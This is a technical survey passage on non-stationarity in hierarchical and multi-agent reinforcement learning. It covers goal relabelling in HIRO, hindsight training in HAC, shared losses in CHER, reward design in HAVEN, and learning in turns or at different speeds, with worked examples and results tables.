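*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces HIRO, a two-level method in which the worker's reward is the negative of its distance from a goal position set by the manager. A worker that moves one metre east towards a goal five metres away receives a reward of −4. If the manager has since learned to set the goal five metres west instead, the same move from the same place receives −6.

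The worker can tell these two cases apart because it sees the goal, whereas a robot with a hidden peer often cannot. But the worker still has difficulty because the mix of goals keeps changing. A worker that has practised mostly eastward goals may suddenly receive westward ones it has barely tried. Kreidieh and colleagues describe such a worker as chasing an unstable target.

The manager's policy also enters the worker's transition probabilities at the step where one goal expires and the next begins:

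$$P_w(s', g' \mid s, g, a) = T(s, a, s')\; \pi_m(s', g')$$

Here $\pi_m(s', g')$ is the probability that the manager picks goal $g'$ in state $s'$. This probability matters only if the worker's value estimates extend past the change of goal. HIRO largely avoids the problem, because each of the worker's records carries the current goal forward by a fixed rule and leaves out the manager's next choice.

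As a result, replay is safer for a lone worker than for its manager. The worker's old records remain valid because the same action towards the same goal would still have the same result, but the manager's remain valid only if the worker would still respond to the goal in the same way.

A manager can also change its instructions too quickly for the worker to learn. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) tested this with a manager that can see which of 12 landmarks is the target but can't move, and a worker that can move but can't see which landmark is the target. The manager's message names a landmark, and the worker's reward is higher the closer it is to that landmark. When the manager could send a new message at every step, the pair did about as well as MADDPG, a method with centralised critics. Holding each message for one extra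 step greatly improved the result. Repeating messages didn't help MADDPG, where a message carries information but doesn't determine the listener's reward.

Brittain and Wei (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Deep Nested Agents*, steady the manager by reducing its exploration rate faster than the worker's, so that the worker can spend longer training under the manager's preferred choice. The manager could settle on a poor choice before the worker has learned to carry out a better one, so Brittain and Wei keep a higher minimum exploration rate for the manager than for the worker.

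### A good goal that the manager abandons

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a manager chooses between two goals. Goal A gives a reward of 10 but is hard to reach, while goal B gives a reward of 4 and is easy to reach.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the worker reaches it | 10 | 4 |
| Worker's success rate early in training | 10% | 80% |
| Manager's early estimate | 1.0 | 3.2 |
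| Worker's success rate after practising A | 90% | 80% |
| Manager's estimate from 80 old and 20 new records of A | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| True value after practice | 9.0 | 3.2 |

The early estimates are correct for the worker's current ability, so the manager chooses B and drops A. Goal A would become the better choice once the worker reached it more than 32% of the time, but the worker never gets to practice it. Ahilan and Dayan expect this when a manager learns alongside untrained workers, because it undervalues goals early on and may discard the ones that are harder to learn. The climbing game has a similar problem.

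Suppose the worker does learn A, perhaps because engineers train it separately, and reaches it 90% of the time. The manager's replay buffer holds 100 records of A, 80 of them from before the worker learned the skill. Their average return is $(80 \times 1 + 20 \times 9)/100 = 2.6$, so the manager still prefers B, even though A is now worth almost three times as much. If the old records stay in the buffer, the estimate for A passes B's 3.2 only once the buffer holds 31 new records. A manager that tries A once in every 20 decisions would need about 220 more decisions to collect the remaining 11.

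*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) frames the task as estimating a goal's value under the current worker. HIRO relabels old records to fit the current worker, whereas hindsight methods rewrite them as if the worker were already optimal.

Kreidieh and colleagues identify another problem, which fresh records alone would not remove. When a goal brings a poor return, the manager can't tell whether the goal was bad or the worker failed to reach it. Suppose goal A yields more than 1 when reached, but the worker fails so often early in training that its average return is 1.0. Goal B yields 1 and succeeds every time. The manager should keep trying A and give up on B, but a critic that learns only average returns gives both the same value. The ambiguity is greatest at the start of training, when the worker fails at almost everything and the manager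 is first learning which goals to prefer. Kreidieh and colleagues respond by including the worker's losses in the manager's objective.

### Drift through three levels

In a deeper hierarchy, a change at the bottom affects every level above it. In Levy and colleagues' formulation, each level's transition function depends on all the policies below it, because a level acts only through the next one down. In the one-two-four team, an update to one robot changes what its middle agent's signals achieve, which changes what the top agent's signals achieve. When the upper agents adapt, they send different signals, so the robots have a new mix to learn from.

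Bychkov (2026), in *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms*, tries to limit such a loop mathematically. The three levels learn in different ways:

- Every 20 milliseconds, each drone adjusts the weights of its own controller by a Hebbian rule, which changes connections according to local activity and uses no reward.
- Every 2 seconds, a coordinator updates its policy by multi-agent reinforcement learning.
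- Every 20 seconds, a meta-learner adjusts the rules by which the drones learn.

The coordinator receives a numerical summary of each drone's controller, known as an embedding. When the drones' weights change, their embeddings change, and the coordinator's policy changes in response. The coordinator also sends the drones a signal that speeds up or slows down their learning, which closes the loop. Bychkov defines four measures of drift over a time interval:

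| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| $D_w$ | the largest change in any drone's weights |
| $D_\phi$ | the largest change in any drone's embedding |
| $D_\pi$ | the largest change in the coordinator's policy in any state, in total variation |
| $D_\theta$ | the change in the meta-learner's parameters |

Two constants link these measures by limiting each level's sensitivity. An embedding changes by at most $L_\phi = 5$ times the change in weights, and the coordinator's policy by at most $L_\pi = 3$ times the change in embeddings. The design caps the change in weights at 0.0001 per update. Since a drone updates 100 times between coordinator updates, its embedding can drift by at most $5 \times 100 \times 0.0001 = 0.05$. If the coordinator updated every 20 seconds instead, the limit would be 0.5. Slowing an upper level therefore helps only if the level below settles between the upper level's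 updates, which these drones don't do because they never stop learning.

Bychkov then adds up the worst-case loss from each level. The team's return falls short of the best possible by at most 47.2 with 10 drones and 129.3 with 100. This limit doesn't grow with time, so the error can't build up indefinitely, though it may oscillate. Coordination accounts for most of the total, 40.9 with 10 drones and 123.0 with 100.

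These figures are too large to be informative. The calculation uses a horizon of 10 coordinator cycles and rewards between −1 and 1, so the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The coordination term exceeds this because the formula allows the coordinator's policy to change by 2.05 in total variation with 10 drones and by 6.15 with 100, although total variation cannot exceed 1. To bring the term below 20, the cap on weight changes would have to be less than half as large for 10 drones and about a seventh as large for 100. Bychkov reports that the relative loss falls from 47% to 13% as the swarm grows, but that comparison multiplies the best possible return by the number of drones without doing the same to the rewards in the bound.

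The proof also rests on strong assumptions. The sensitivity constants must hold everywhere, the drones' weights must decay towards zero, and messages must arrive without delay. The most important assumption is that some *fixed* decision process exists in which drift does at least as much harm as it does in the real, changing system. This assumes away much of the difficulty of non-stationarity. Bychkov supports the result with a numerical illustration, putting typical parameter values into the formulas, and leaves simulation for future work.

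### Whether more levels make it worse

Kreidieh and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in hierarchies with more than two levels, but they trained only two-level hierarchies. Manenti and Iannelli prove convergence only for two levels and suggest how the result might extend to deeper hierarchies.

The limit $\sqrt{k\epsilon/2}$ can be used to estimate roughly what an extra level adds, if $k$ counts all the decisions that other agents make while one signal is in force. In the one-two-four team, one choice by the top agent covers four decisions by the middle agents and 16 moves by the robots. If the divergence between each agent's old and new policies is at most 0.01, the top agent's transition probabilities can shift by up to $\sqrt{20 \times 0.01/2} \approx 0.32$. Without the middle level, a manager directing the four robots over the same 16 moves would face a shift of up to 0.28. By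 this estimate, the number of decisions that a signal covers matters more than the number of levels. The estimate covers only one round of updates and ignores how the levels then react to one another.

Levy and colleagues trained agents with one, two and three levels on grid worlds and simulated robots, and in every task three levels beat two and two beat one. However, their method trains each level as if the levels below were already optimal, which removes much of the instability. The results suggest that adding levels improves performance when this correction is used. Measuring how depth affects the instability itself would require comparing two and three levels without the correction.

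### Holding the worker still

The most direct way to isolate the effect of a changing worker is to freeze it. Nachum and colleagues trained a worker, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, on random goals for two million steps, then froze it and trained only the manager. In a simple task, collecting apples and avoiding bombs, the frozen worker did clearly better than the full method, in which both levels learned together and the manager corrected its old records. In harder navigation tasks, such as pushing a block into a chasm to make a bridge, freezing the worker worsened performance. They attribute this to the different skills that each stage of those tasks requires, which the frozen worker could no longer learn.

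Freezing the worker also removed its exploration, so the gain in the simple task can't be attributed only to the end of its learning. In another test, both levels kept learning but the manager used its old records uncorrected. This often worked well, though it did clearly worse than the corrected version in the hardest tasks. Changes in the worker therefore do reduce performance, but preventing it from adapting may reduce performance more.

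Ahilan and Dayan tried a milder version, in which the workers trained alone for the first 10 of 100 epochs while an untrained manager issued goals, and then both levels learned together. This improved results with 12 landmarks, but even without it their hierarchy beat MADDPG and a set of independent learners.

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower level that never learns. A fixed controller steers each agent towards its current goal and adjusts any movement that would risk a collision, so a given set of goals has the same effect throughout training. Policies trained with three agents and three obstacles also worked with up to 21 of either. The method outperformed other approaches to safe multi-agent learning, but those differ from it in many respects, so the advantage can't be credited to the fixed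 controller alone. The agents' goal-setting policies still learn at the same time, so each agent's peers keep changing. The approach also requires engineers to write a good controller by hand, which is easier for steering around obstacles than for most of what workers have to learn.

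## Correcting old experience and sharing losses between levels

If the worker has to keep learning, engineers can instead change what the manager learns from. HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), a method from Levy and colleagues, both rewrite the manager's old records. Kreidieh and colleagues leave the records unchanged and add the worker's return to the manager's objective. *HAVEN* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) links the levels of a whole team through their rewards. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) cites HIRO and HAC as ways of decoupling the training of the levels. Both methods make the manager's learning less sensitive to changes in the worker, but HIRO needs detailed access to the worker.

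### Relabelling goals to fit the current worker

For each goal, HIRO stores the states the worker passed through, the actions it took, the total reward and the final state. When the manager later trains on that record, HIRO replaces only the goal, choosing the one that would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions.

Checking every possible goal would take too long, so Nachum and colleagues score ten candidates: the original goal, the displacement the worker actually achieved, and eight random goals from a normal distribution centred on that displacement. Let $\mu_w(s,g)$ be the action the current worker picks in state $s$ for goal $g$, before any exploration noise. The score of a candidate $\tilde g$ is

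$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \big\| a_i - \mu_w(s_i, \tilde g_i) \big\|^2$$

which rises and falls with the log-probability of the recorded actions. Here $\tilde g_i$ is the candidate adjusted for the distance already covered, so that it keeps pointing at the same place.

Suppose a robot on a line received the goal "six metres east" and moved one metre in each of two steps. The worker has since become faster and now covers half the remaining distance at every step. Given the original goal, it would now move 3 metres from the start and 2.5 metres from the one-metre mark, so the squared differences from the recorded moves add up to $4 + 2.25 = 6.25$. A goal of two metres, the distance the robot actually covered, gives an error of 0.25, and a randomly sampled goal of 2.5 metres gives 0.125. The algorithm therefore relabels the record with the goal that has the lowest error, "two and a half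 metres east".

Nachum and colleagues also tried the importance weights that Foerster and colleagues used among peers. Each weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps taken toward a goal, so if the current worker is half as likely as the earlier one to take each of ten recorded actions, the weight drops to about 0.001. The estimates were right on average but varied too much to be useful.

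In its original results, HIRO far outperformed other hierarchical methods. In Ant Fall, a task that requires bridging a chasm with a block, HIRO succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 7% for the best competitor. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, and *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) each reran HIRO and reported much lower figures.

| HIRO's success rate | Nachum and colleagues | Srivastava and Jerath | *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* |
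|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Runs | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant Maze | 99% | 79% | – |
| Ant Push | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Ant Fall | 66% | 6% | 10% |

The original figures are for the best policy found at any point in training, which makes an unstable method look better, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Kreidieh and colleagues had more success with their own version of HIRO, in which relabelling helped about as much as in the original work. Whether HIRO does better or worse than a new method in a recent comparison may therefore depend heavily on the implementation.

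### Where relabelling goes wrong

The score compares actions only at the recorded states. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that even under the best candidate, the current worker would not take exactly the recorded actions, so it would soon reach different states, and the error would build up over the life of the goal. The paper proposes learning a model of the environment and using it to simulate where the current worker would go under each candidate.

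A more basic problem is that relabelling changes which goal the manager learns about. In the robot example, a record of "six metres east" becomes a record of "two and a half metres east", so the manager gets no direct information about what "six metres east" now achieves. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* found that only 27.9% of the relabelled records in 16 trained systems kept their original goal.

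The method it proposes, HTB, relies on the fact that a single step never goes out of date. If action $a$ in state $s$ once led to $s'$ and reward $r$, it can do so again whichever worker takes it and whatever the goal. HTB therefore estimates the value of an action for any goal $g$ with $t$ steps left before the manager's next decision:

$$Q_t(s,g,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + C_t\,\big], \qquad C_t = \begin{cases} V_{t-1}(s',g) & \text{if } t > 1 \\ \gamma\, V_k(s',g') & \text{if } t = 1 \end{cases}$$

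Here $V_t(s,g)$ is the value of $Q_t$ at the action the current worker would choose, and $g'$ is the manager's next goal. The countdown matters because the same state and goal have different values with one step left and with nine. Errors accumulate when many one-step estimates are chained, so HTB gives these estimates only 5% of the weight in training and the other 95% to longer stretches of recorded reward, with or without relabelling.

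With relabelling, HTB succeeded in 32.8% of Ant Fall attempts, against 9.6% for HIRO. With only five runs, the advantage could be anywhere from 9 to 39 percentage points, and the 14-point advantage in Ant Push could be chance. But in a simulated arm task with sparse rewards, switching relabelling off raised HTB's success from 32% to 96%. Relabelling was often a poor choice in the arm and maze reaching experiments, and 60 of the 64 configurations in the arm tasks did better without it. In Ant Push and Ant Fall, whether it helped or hurt depended on the weighting. Relabelling is still used, for example in *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025).

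### Training each level as if the one below were competent

In HAC, Levy and colleagues avoid non-stationarity by training the manager on records constructed to look as if a perfect worker had produced them. Such a worker would reach every goal within its range, so the manager's transitions would never change.

In their example, a robot is heading for a flag. The manager sets a nearby position as a goal, and the worker has up to $H = 5$ moves to get there. It misses and ends at position $s_1$. HAC then draws on three kinds of record:

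- **Hindsight actions.** The algorithm stores $s_1$ as the goal the manager set, with a reward of −1 because the robot has not reached the flag. A perfect worker sent to $s_1$ would also have ended at $s_1$, so this record stays valid however the real worker changes.
- **Hindsight goals.** The algorithm copies the episode and replaces the flag with a position the robot did reach. The last step of the copy earns 0 instead of −1, so even a failed episode contains an example of success. Every level trains on such copies, including the worker.
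- **Subgoal tests.** For 30% of goals, the levels below act without exploration noise. If they still miss, the manager receives a record of its original goal with a penalty of $-H$, here −5, and a discount rate of 0, so that nothing later in the episode counts.

The tests are necessary because hindsight actions cover only places the worker has reached within $H$ moves. The manager's estimates for more distant goals could be arbitrary, even very high. When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, the upper levels learned to set goals the lower levels could not reach. When they penalised every miss, including those caused by exploration noise, performance also fell, probably because the manager came to prefer goals that were too close.

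If a perfect worker could reach a goal but the current one can't, the goal gets a mixture of both signals. Suppose $H$ is 10 and the manager has ten records of such a goal, nine from hindsight with a target of −2 and one failed test at −10. The average is −2.8, only slightly worse than the −2 the goal would get with a perfect worker. The manager therefore keeps setting the goal, and the worker gets to practise it.

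Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels, using 50 trials in each grid world and at least seven in each continuous task. HAC was the first method to train three levels together in continuous tasks. The three-level agents used $H = 10$, so one top-level goal could cover 100 moves, whereas a two-level manager's goal covered 20 to 30. That longer reach may explain some of the third level's advantage.

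The two-level version also beat HIRO on pendulum, robot arm and ant tasks. But HIRO didn't use hindsight goals, which help greatly when rewards are rare, so the comparison doesn't show which method handles a changing worker better.

HAC works only if the manager's reward depends on where the worker ends up and not on the route. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* gives the example of two workers that reach the same place, one collecting a reward of 1 on the way and the other 10. Renaming the goal doesn't make those returns interchangeable. In the task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs, the reward also depends on the route, because the ant earns it along the way.

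The zero discount in failed tests also lets the manager avoid penalties expected later in the episode by setting an impossible goal at once, since rewards after the failed test don't count. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* prevents this by counting those rewards.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, examine a different drawback of HAC: the manager must keep each goal until the worker reaches it or runs out of moves. They keep this rule during training, where it helps exploration, but afterwards let the manager choose a goal at every step. In a small grid world that they solve exactly, this change cuts the expected journey from 12 steps to 11, and training the manager to choose at every step cuts it to 8. If the manager and worker were separate machines, the manager would have to send a message at every step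 to achieve these shorter journeys.

### Adding the worker's return to the manager's objective

Kreidieh and colleagues call their method CHER, for cooperative hierarchical reinforcement learning. If $\eta_m$ is the manager's expected return from the task and $\eta_w$ the worker's expected return for approaching its goals, CHER trains the manager to maximise

$$\eta_m' = \eta_m + \lambda\, \eta_w, \qquad \eta_w = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k} \gamma^t\, r_w(s_t, g_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

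The worker's reward $r_w$ is the negative of its distance from the goal, as in HIRO. Suppose two goals both earn three apples on average, but the worker's return is −100 for one and −20 for the other. With $\lambda = 0.01$, their scores are 2.0 and 2.8, so the manager prefers the goal that the worker can get closer to.

To train the manager on $\eta_w$, the algorithm treats the goal as a direct connection between the two networks. The extra part of the manager's gradient is

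$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_m} g_t \;\nabla_g \Big( r_w(s_t, g, a_t) + \mu_w(s_t, g)\, \nabla_a Q_w(s_t, g_t, a) \Big)\Big]$$

evaluated at the current goal and action, where $\theta_m$ are the manager's parameters and $Q_w$ is the worker's critic. The term in $r_w$ covers the direct effect of moving the goal nearer or farther. The other term covers the indirect effect: a different goal changes the worker's action, and the worker's critic estimates whether that change is an improvement.

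Kreidieh and colleagues ran each method ten times on four tasks, with a different $\lambda$ for most tasks. "Plain hierarchy" in the table means the same system with $\lambda = 0$.

| Task | $\lambda$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather: collect apples, avoid bombs | 0.01 | Return of 4.10, against 3.04 for the plain hierarchy |
| Ant Maze: walk round a U-shaped corridor | 0.005 | About as fast as HIRO in training steps, with better final performance and less computing time |
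| Bipedal Soccer: dribble a ball to a target | 0.01 | Solved in half the steps HIRO needed; HAC failed |
| Single-Lane Highway: smooth out traffic jams | 0.02 | Return of 4,546, against 3,852 for the plain hierarchy |

HAC failed in Kreidieh and colleagues' soccer task, although it had beaten HIRO in Levy and colleagues' experiments. To compare the methods fairly, Kreidieh and colleagues had replaced HAC's all-or-nothing worker rewards with rewards based on distance. Their tasks also reward what happens along the way. Adding CHER's gradient to HAC improved its performance in Ant Gather, but CHER alone still did better.

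In Ant Gather, very small values of $\lambda$ improved the worker's return but barely changed the task return. Moderate values slowed early progress but gave the best final results. Large values slowed training further or stopped it, without making the worker much better at reaching its goals.

The formula suggests why. If $\lambda$ rises to 0.5 in the apple example, the two useful goals score −47 and −7. A goal right next to the robot that earns no apples but gives the worker a return of −5 scores −2.5, so the manager does best by setting goals that require almost no movement. The formula also adds the two returns into a single number, so it doesn't quite let the manager distinguish a poor goal from one that the worker can't reach yet, as Kreidieh and colleagues hoped it would. In the two-goal example, adding the returns would push the manager even further towards the easy goal.

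CHER made the manager's problem more stable. The worker's policy changed less between updates than in the plain hierarchy, by an amount that depended on $\lambda$. It is less clear how much of the improvement in returns came from this stability and how much from better-chosen goals.

More recent methods give the manager similar information without the gradient. In *Automated co-design of high-performance thermodynamic cycles via graph-based hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2026), a manager designs a thermodynamic cycle step by step, and a worker determines how well the finished cycle performs. The algorithm adds that performance figure to the manager's reward for each step, weighted by 0.9 and discounted for earlier steps. The high weight is less risky than it would be in CHER because the figure measures success at the task itself.

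Srivastava and Jerath reward the manager for setting goals with predictable outcomes. A separate network learns from three items, the starting state, the goal and the state reached $c$ steps later, and predicts a spread of possible end states. The total variance of that prediction becomes a penalty:

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+c}, g_{t+c}) - \Phi(s_t, g_t), \qquad \Phi(s,g) = -\beta\, \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(s_{\text{end}} \mid s, g)$$

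Because each penalty reappears with the opposite sign at the next decision, the penalties largely cancel over an episode. They are meant to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In Ant Fall, where a badly placed block can't be recovered, the method reached 37%, against 6% for HIRO and 0% for HRAC. HRAC, which the method builds on, limits the manager to goals within the worker's reach. In Ant Push and Ant Maze, the differences were within the noise. When goals lasted 50 steps or more, outcomes became hard to predict and training became unstable. The prediction network also faces non-stationarity, because the worker it models keeps changing.

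### Paired rewards for a team

HIRO, HAC and CHER have a single agent at each level. HAVEN, by Xu and colleagues, has several agents, each with an upper and a lower policy. Every three steps, the upper policy picks one of eight *macro actions*, which are labels with no preset meaning. The lower policy takes this label as an input when choosing moves. The method therefore has to handle changes among peers as well as between levels.

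At both levels, the peers learn with QMIX, a CTDE method in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a central network, used only in training, combines these estimates into a value for the whole team. The combination guarantees that when each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate, the resulting joint action also has the highest estimated value for the team.

For the levels, they design the two rewards as a pair. The upper level's reward $R_T$ is the team reward summed over the $k$ steps of a macro action. The lower level receives the team reward $r^e_t$ at each step plus an equal share of the upper level's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than the upper critic expected:

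$$r_t = r^e_t + \frac{A^h}{k}, \qquad A^h = \mathbb{E}\big[R_T + \gamma V^h(s_{T+1}) - V^h(s_T)\big]$$

Suppose the team earns 0, 1 and 2 over three steps, the upper critic valued the starting state at 9 and the next at 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The advantage is $3 + 9 - 9 = 3$. Splitting it equally adds 1 to each step's reward, so the lower policies train on rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The bonus indicates that the stretch as a whole went well, and the team reward shows which steps contributed.

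HAVEN recalculates the bonus whenever it draws a record from the replay buffer, so this part of the reward never goes out of date. $R_T$ and the next state in the upper level's record do go out of date, because they reflect what the lower policies did at the time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting value estimates differ from the true ones. They also prove that improving either level improves the joint policy, but the proof assumes that one level stays fixed while the other changes, that discount rates are close to 1, and that $k$ is small.

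Xu and colleagues tested HAVEN on nine StarCraft II maps (three easy, four hard and two "super hard"). It did significantly better than QMIX and many other methods, including two hierarchical ones. Its lead was clearest on three of the most difficult maps, including one with 27 marines against 30. It also improved on QMIX and VDN, a simpler method of combining values, in four football scenarios.

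When Xu and colleagues removed either half of the lower level's reward in HAVEN, performance fell on both maps they tested. On one of the super hard maps, agents trained on the advantage alone did far worse than the rest, as one would expect when every step in a stretch earns the same reward. Longer macro actions also reduced performance. Xu and colleagues didn't compare HAVEN with HIRO, HAC or CHER, so we can't tell from these results whether reward design works better than relabelling or shared gradients.

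### What each repair must know about the other level

| Method | What training needs from the other level | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO | Each of the worker's states and actions, and its current policy | The original goal often gets no direct update |
| HTB | The same, plus the reward at each step | Old records must cover the actions the worker now takes |
| HAC | The state reached, and a way to switch off exploration during tests | Reward must not depend on the route |
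| CHER | Gradients through the worker's policy and critic | $\lambda$ needs tuning for each task |
| Srivastava and Jerath | The starting state, the goal and the end state | Predictable goals must also be useful |
| HAVEN | The upper level's value estimates, and data from all agents | Training is central |

These requirements are easy to meet in a single simulator, because the training program already holds every network. They matter more in a decentralised system, because relabelling and loss sharing both widen the interface between agents. Designers of such systems want *loose coupling*, where agents affect each other only through a narrow, fixed interface, so that one can be replaced or retrained without rebuilding the rest.

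In the ant tasks, a goal consists of 15 numbers. To relabel its records for the current worker, a manager on another machine would need a fresh copy of HIRO's worker network, which is far larger. The network has two hidden layers of 300 units, so the connections between those layers alone account for 90,000 weights, and the worker updates them at every step.

The worker could keep its network private and answer queries instead. For HIRO, the manager would send ten candidate goals for each old record and receive ten scores. For CHER, the worker would return a gradient of 15 numbers for each state. These messages are much smaller than a network, but the manager would need them from the latest version of the worker for every batch it trains on. CHER also wouldn't work with a worker that lacks a differentiable policy, such as a hand-written controller.

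HAC and the method of Srivastava and Jerath fit a decentralised design better because the manager can learn mostly from where the worker ended up. However, both have been tested only on single robots. With several workers, where each one ends up also depends on what the others do, and neither method corrects for that.

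## Learning in turns and at different speeds

Relabelling and shared losses change what an agent learns from, but engineers can also change when and how fast each agent learns. In the three-agent estimation problem, having the agents learn in turns was enough to make a diverging process converge.

### One agent at a time

In *sequential best response*, one agent trains until it finds its best response to the others' fixed policies. It then freezes its policy and the next agent trains. Nekoei and colleagues trace the idea to fictitious play, a 1951 procedure for solving games.

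Their proof that the team's performance never falls is short. Let $J(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ be the team's expected return when two agents use policies with parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. Agent 1 picks the $\theta^1$ that maximises $J$ while $\theta^2$ stays fixed. It could have kept its old policy, so the return can't fall. The same holds when agent 2 takes its turn:

$$J(\theta^1_0, \theta^2_0) \le J(\theta^1_1, \theta^2_0) \le J(\theta^1_1, \theta^2_1) \le \dots$$

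Because rewards are bounded, this sequence must approach some limit $J^\star$. If agent 1 could still gain at this limit by changing only its own policy, its next turn would raise the return above $J^\star$, which is impossible. The same holds for agent 2, and the argument extends to any number of agents.

Two agents might still do better than that limit by changing together. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game that illustrates this when four agents play it. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the choices are 0, 0, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 0, 0, and nothing otherwise. If the agents have settled on 0, 1, 0, 1, no single change earns anything, but the team would earn 1 if agents 2 and 3 both switched.

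A little exploration gets this team unstuck, because agent 3 will sometimes play 1, and agent 2 then does better by playing 0. It isn't enough in the climbing game when both agents are stuck playing B.

Taking turns is also slow. In a team of ten, each agent spends nine tenths of the training frozen. Neural-network agents only approximate a best response, so the return can dip during training. Turns aren't always necessary, either. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared sequential and simultaneous versions of one method in two small repeated games, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with two and four players, and reports that both versions reached similar solutions.

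### A fast learner and a slow one

Instead of freezing one learner, engineers can slow it down. The relevant theory is *two-timescale stochastic approximation*. Stochastic approximation means solving a problem by many small corrections based on noisy measurements, as Q-learning does. *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025) credits the version with two speeds to Ermoliev in 1983 and Borkar in 1997. Suppose one learner has parameters $x$ and the other has parameters $y$:

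$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n\big[f(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}\big], \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + b_n\big[g(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}\big], \qquad \frac{a_n}{b_n} \to 0$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ give the average direction in which each learner moves. Both step sizes shrink, but $a_n$ shrinks faster, so $x$ becomes ever slower relative to $y$. Eventually $x$ moves so little that $y$ has time to settle at $y^*(x)$, the right answer for the current $x$. The slow learner's partner then always responds with $y^*(x)$, which depends on $x$ in a fixed way, so the slow learner's problem is stationary too. The argument works only if $y$ would settle for every fixed $x$, and if $x$ would settle against a partner that responds with $y^*(x)$.

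*Nonasymptotic CLT and Error Bounds for Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) uses steps proportional to $k^{-a}$ for the fast learner and $k^{-b}$ for the slow one, with $1/2 < a < b < 1$. If $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$, and both steps start at the same size, the slow step is about an eighth of the fast one after 1,000 updates and a sixty-third after a million. By then the slow step is about 1/250,000 of its starting size, so the slow learner has almost stopped. *$O(1/k)$ Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) lists several convergence results in which both steps shrink in proportion to $1/k$, so the ratio between them stays constant.

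Engineers who train neural networks often keep the step sizes constant, so the ratio never reaches zero and some error remains. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, bound this error for a fast step $\alpha$ and a slow step $\beta$. It is of order

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this comes to 0.02, up to a constant factor. Slowing the slow learner tenfold roughly halves the value, to 0.0101. Slowing that learner further barely helps, because the remaining error comes from the fast learner's step size.

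Actor-critic methods often use two learning speeds, with the actor learning more slowly than the critic. Different speeds can also help competing agents. Nekoei and colleagues cite a result by Daskalakis and colleagues that two policy-gradient learners in a zero-sum game converge to an equilibrium if their learning rates follow a two-timescale rule.

### Taking turns at being fast

Cooperative teams often have no obvious reason to make the same agent always learn slowly, so Nekoei and colleagues rotate the roles in a method they call *multi-timescale learning*. One agent learns at a fast rate while all the others learn at a slow rate, and every $s$ training steps the fast role passes to the next agent. With three agents and $s = 100$, agent 1 is fast for the first hundred steps, agent 2 for the next hundred and agent 3 for the hundred after that, and then the cycle repeats.

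Several familiar schemes are special cases of this method. If all agents learn at the same rate, the result is independent learning, and if the slow rate is zero, it is sequential learning. If the agents never switch roles, it is the ordinary two-timescale scheme. Nekoei and colleagues do not prove convergence for the settings in between.

They tested the idea with PPO and with Q-learning on 12 cooperative tasks for teams of two to ten agents. The tasks came from four environments: simple movement games, foraging on a grid, a simulated warehouse and StarCraft battles. The table gives the scores across all 12 tasks, scaled so that 0 is the lowest return on a task and 1 is the highest.

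| Learner | Measure | Independent | Multi-timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Mean | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| PPO | Median | 0.578 | 0.714 |
| Q-learning | Mean | 0.363 | 0.404 |
| Q-learning | Median | 0.464 | 0.507 |

PPO gained most in a ten-agent StarCraft battle, two warehouse tasks and a game in which one agent has to tell another where to go. It gained nothing in a game of tag or in the larger warehouse. Q-learning gained nothing in a StarCraft battle of three units against five. In two of the warehouse tasks, both versions of Q-learning earned almost no reward, so changing the learning rate made no useful difference. Q-learners that strictly took turns sometimes beat independent ones, for example in tag, but still did worse than multi-timescale learners.

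The main comparison somewhat favours the multi-timescale method, because it has more settings to tune. In three of the four environments, the search covered 210 combinations of two different learning rates and a switching period, but only seven learning rates for the independent agents. The best of 210 noisy results tends to look better than the best of seven. Nekoei and colleagues checked this by giving both versions of Q-learning the same tuning budget of 50 trials. The multi-timescale version still did better on 7 of 10 tasks, so tuning probably explains only part of its advantage.

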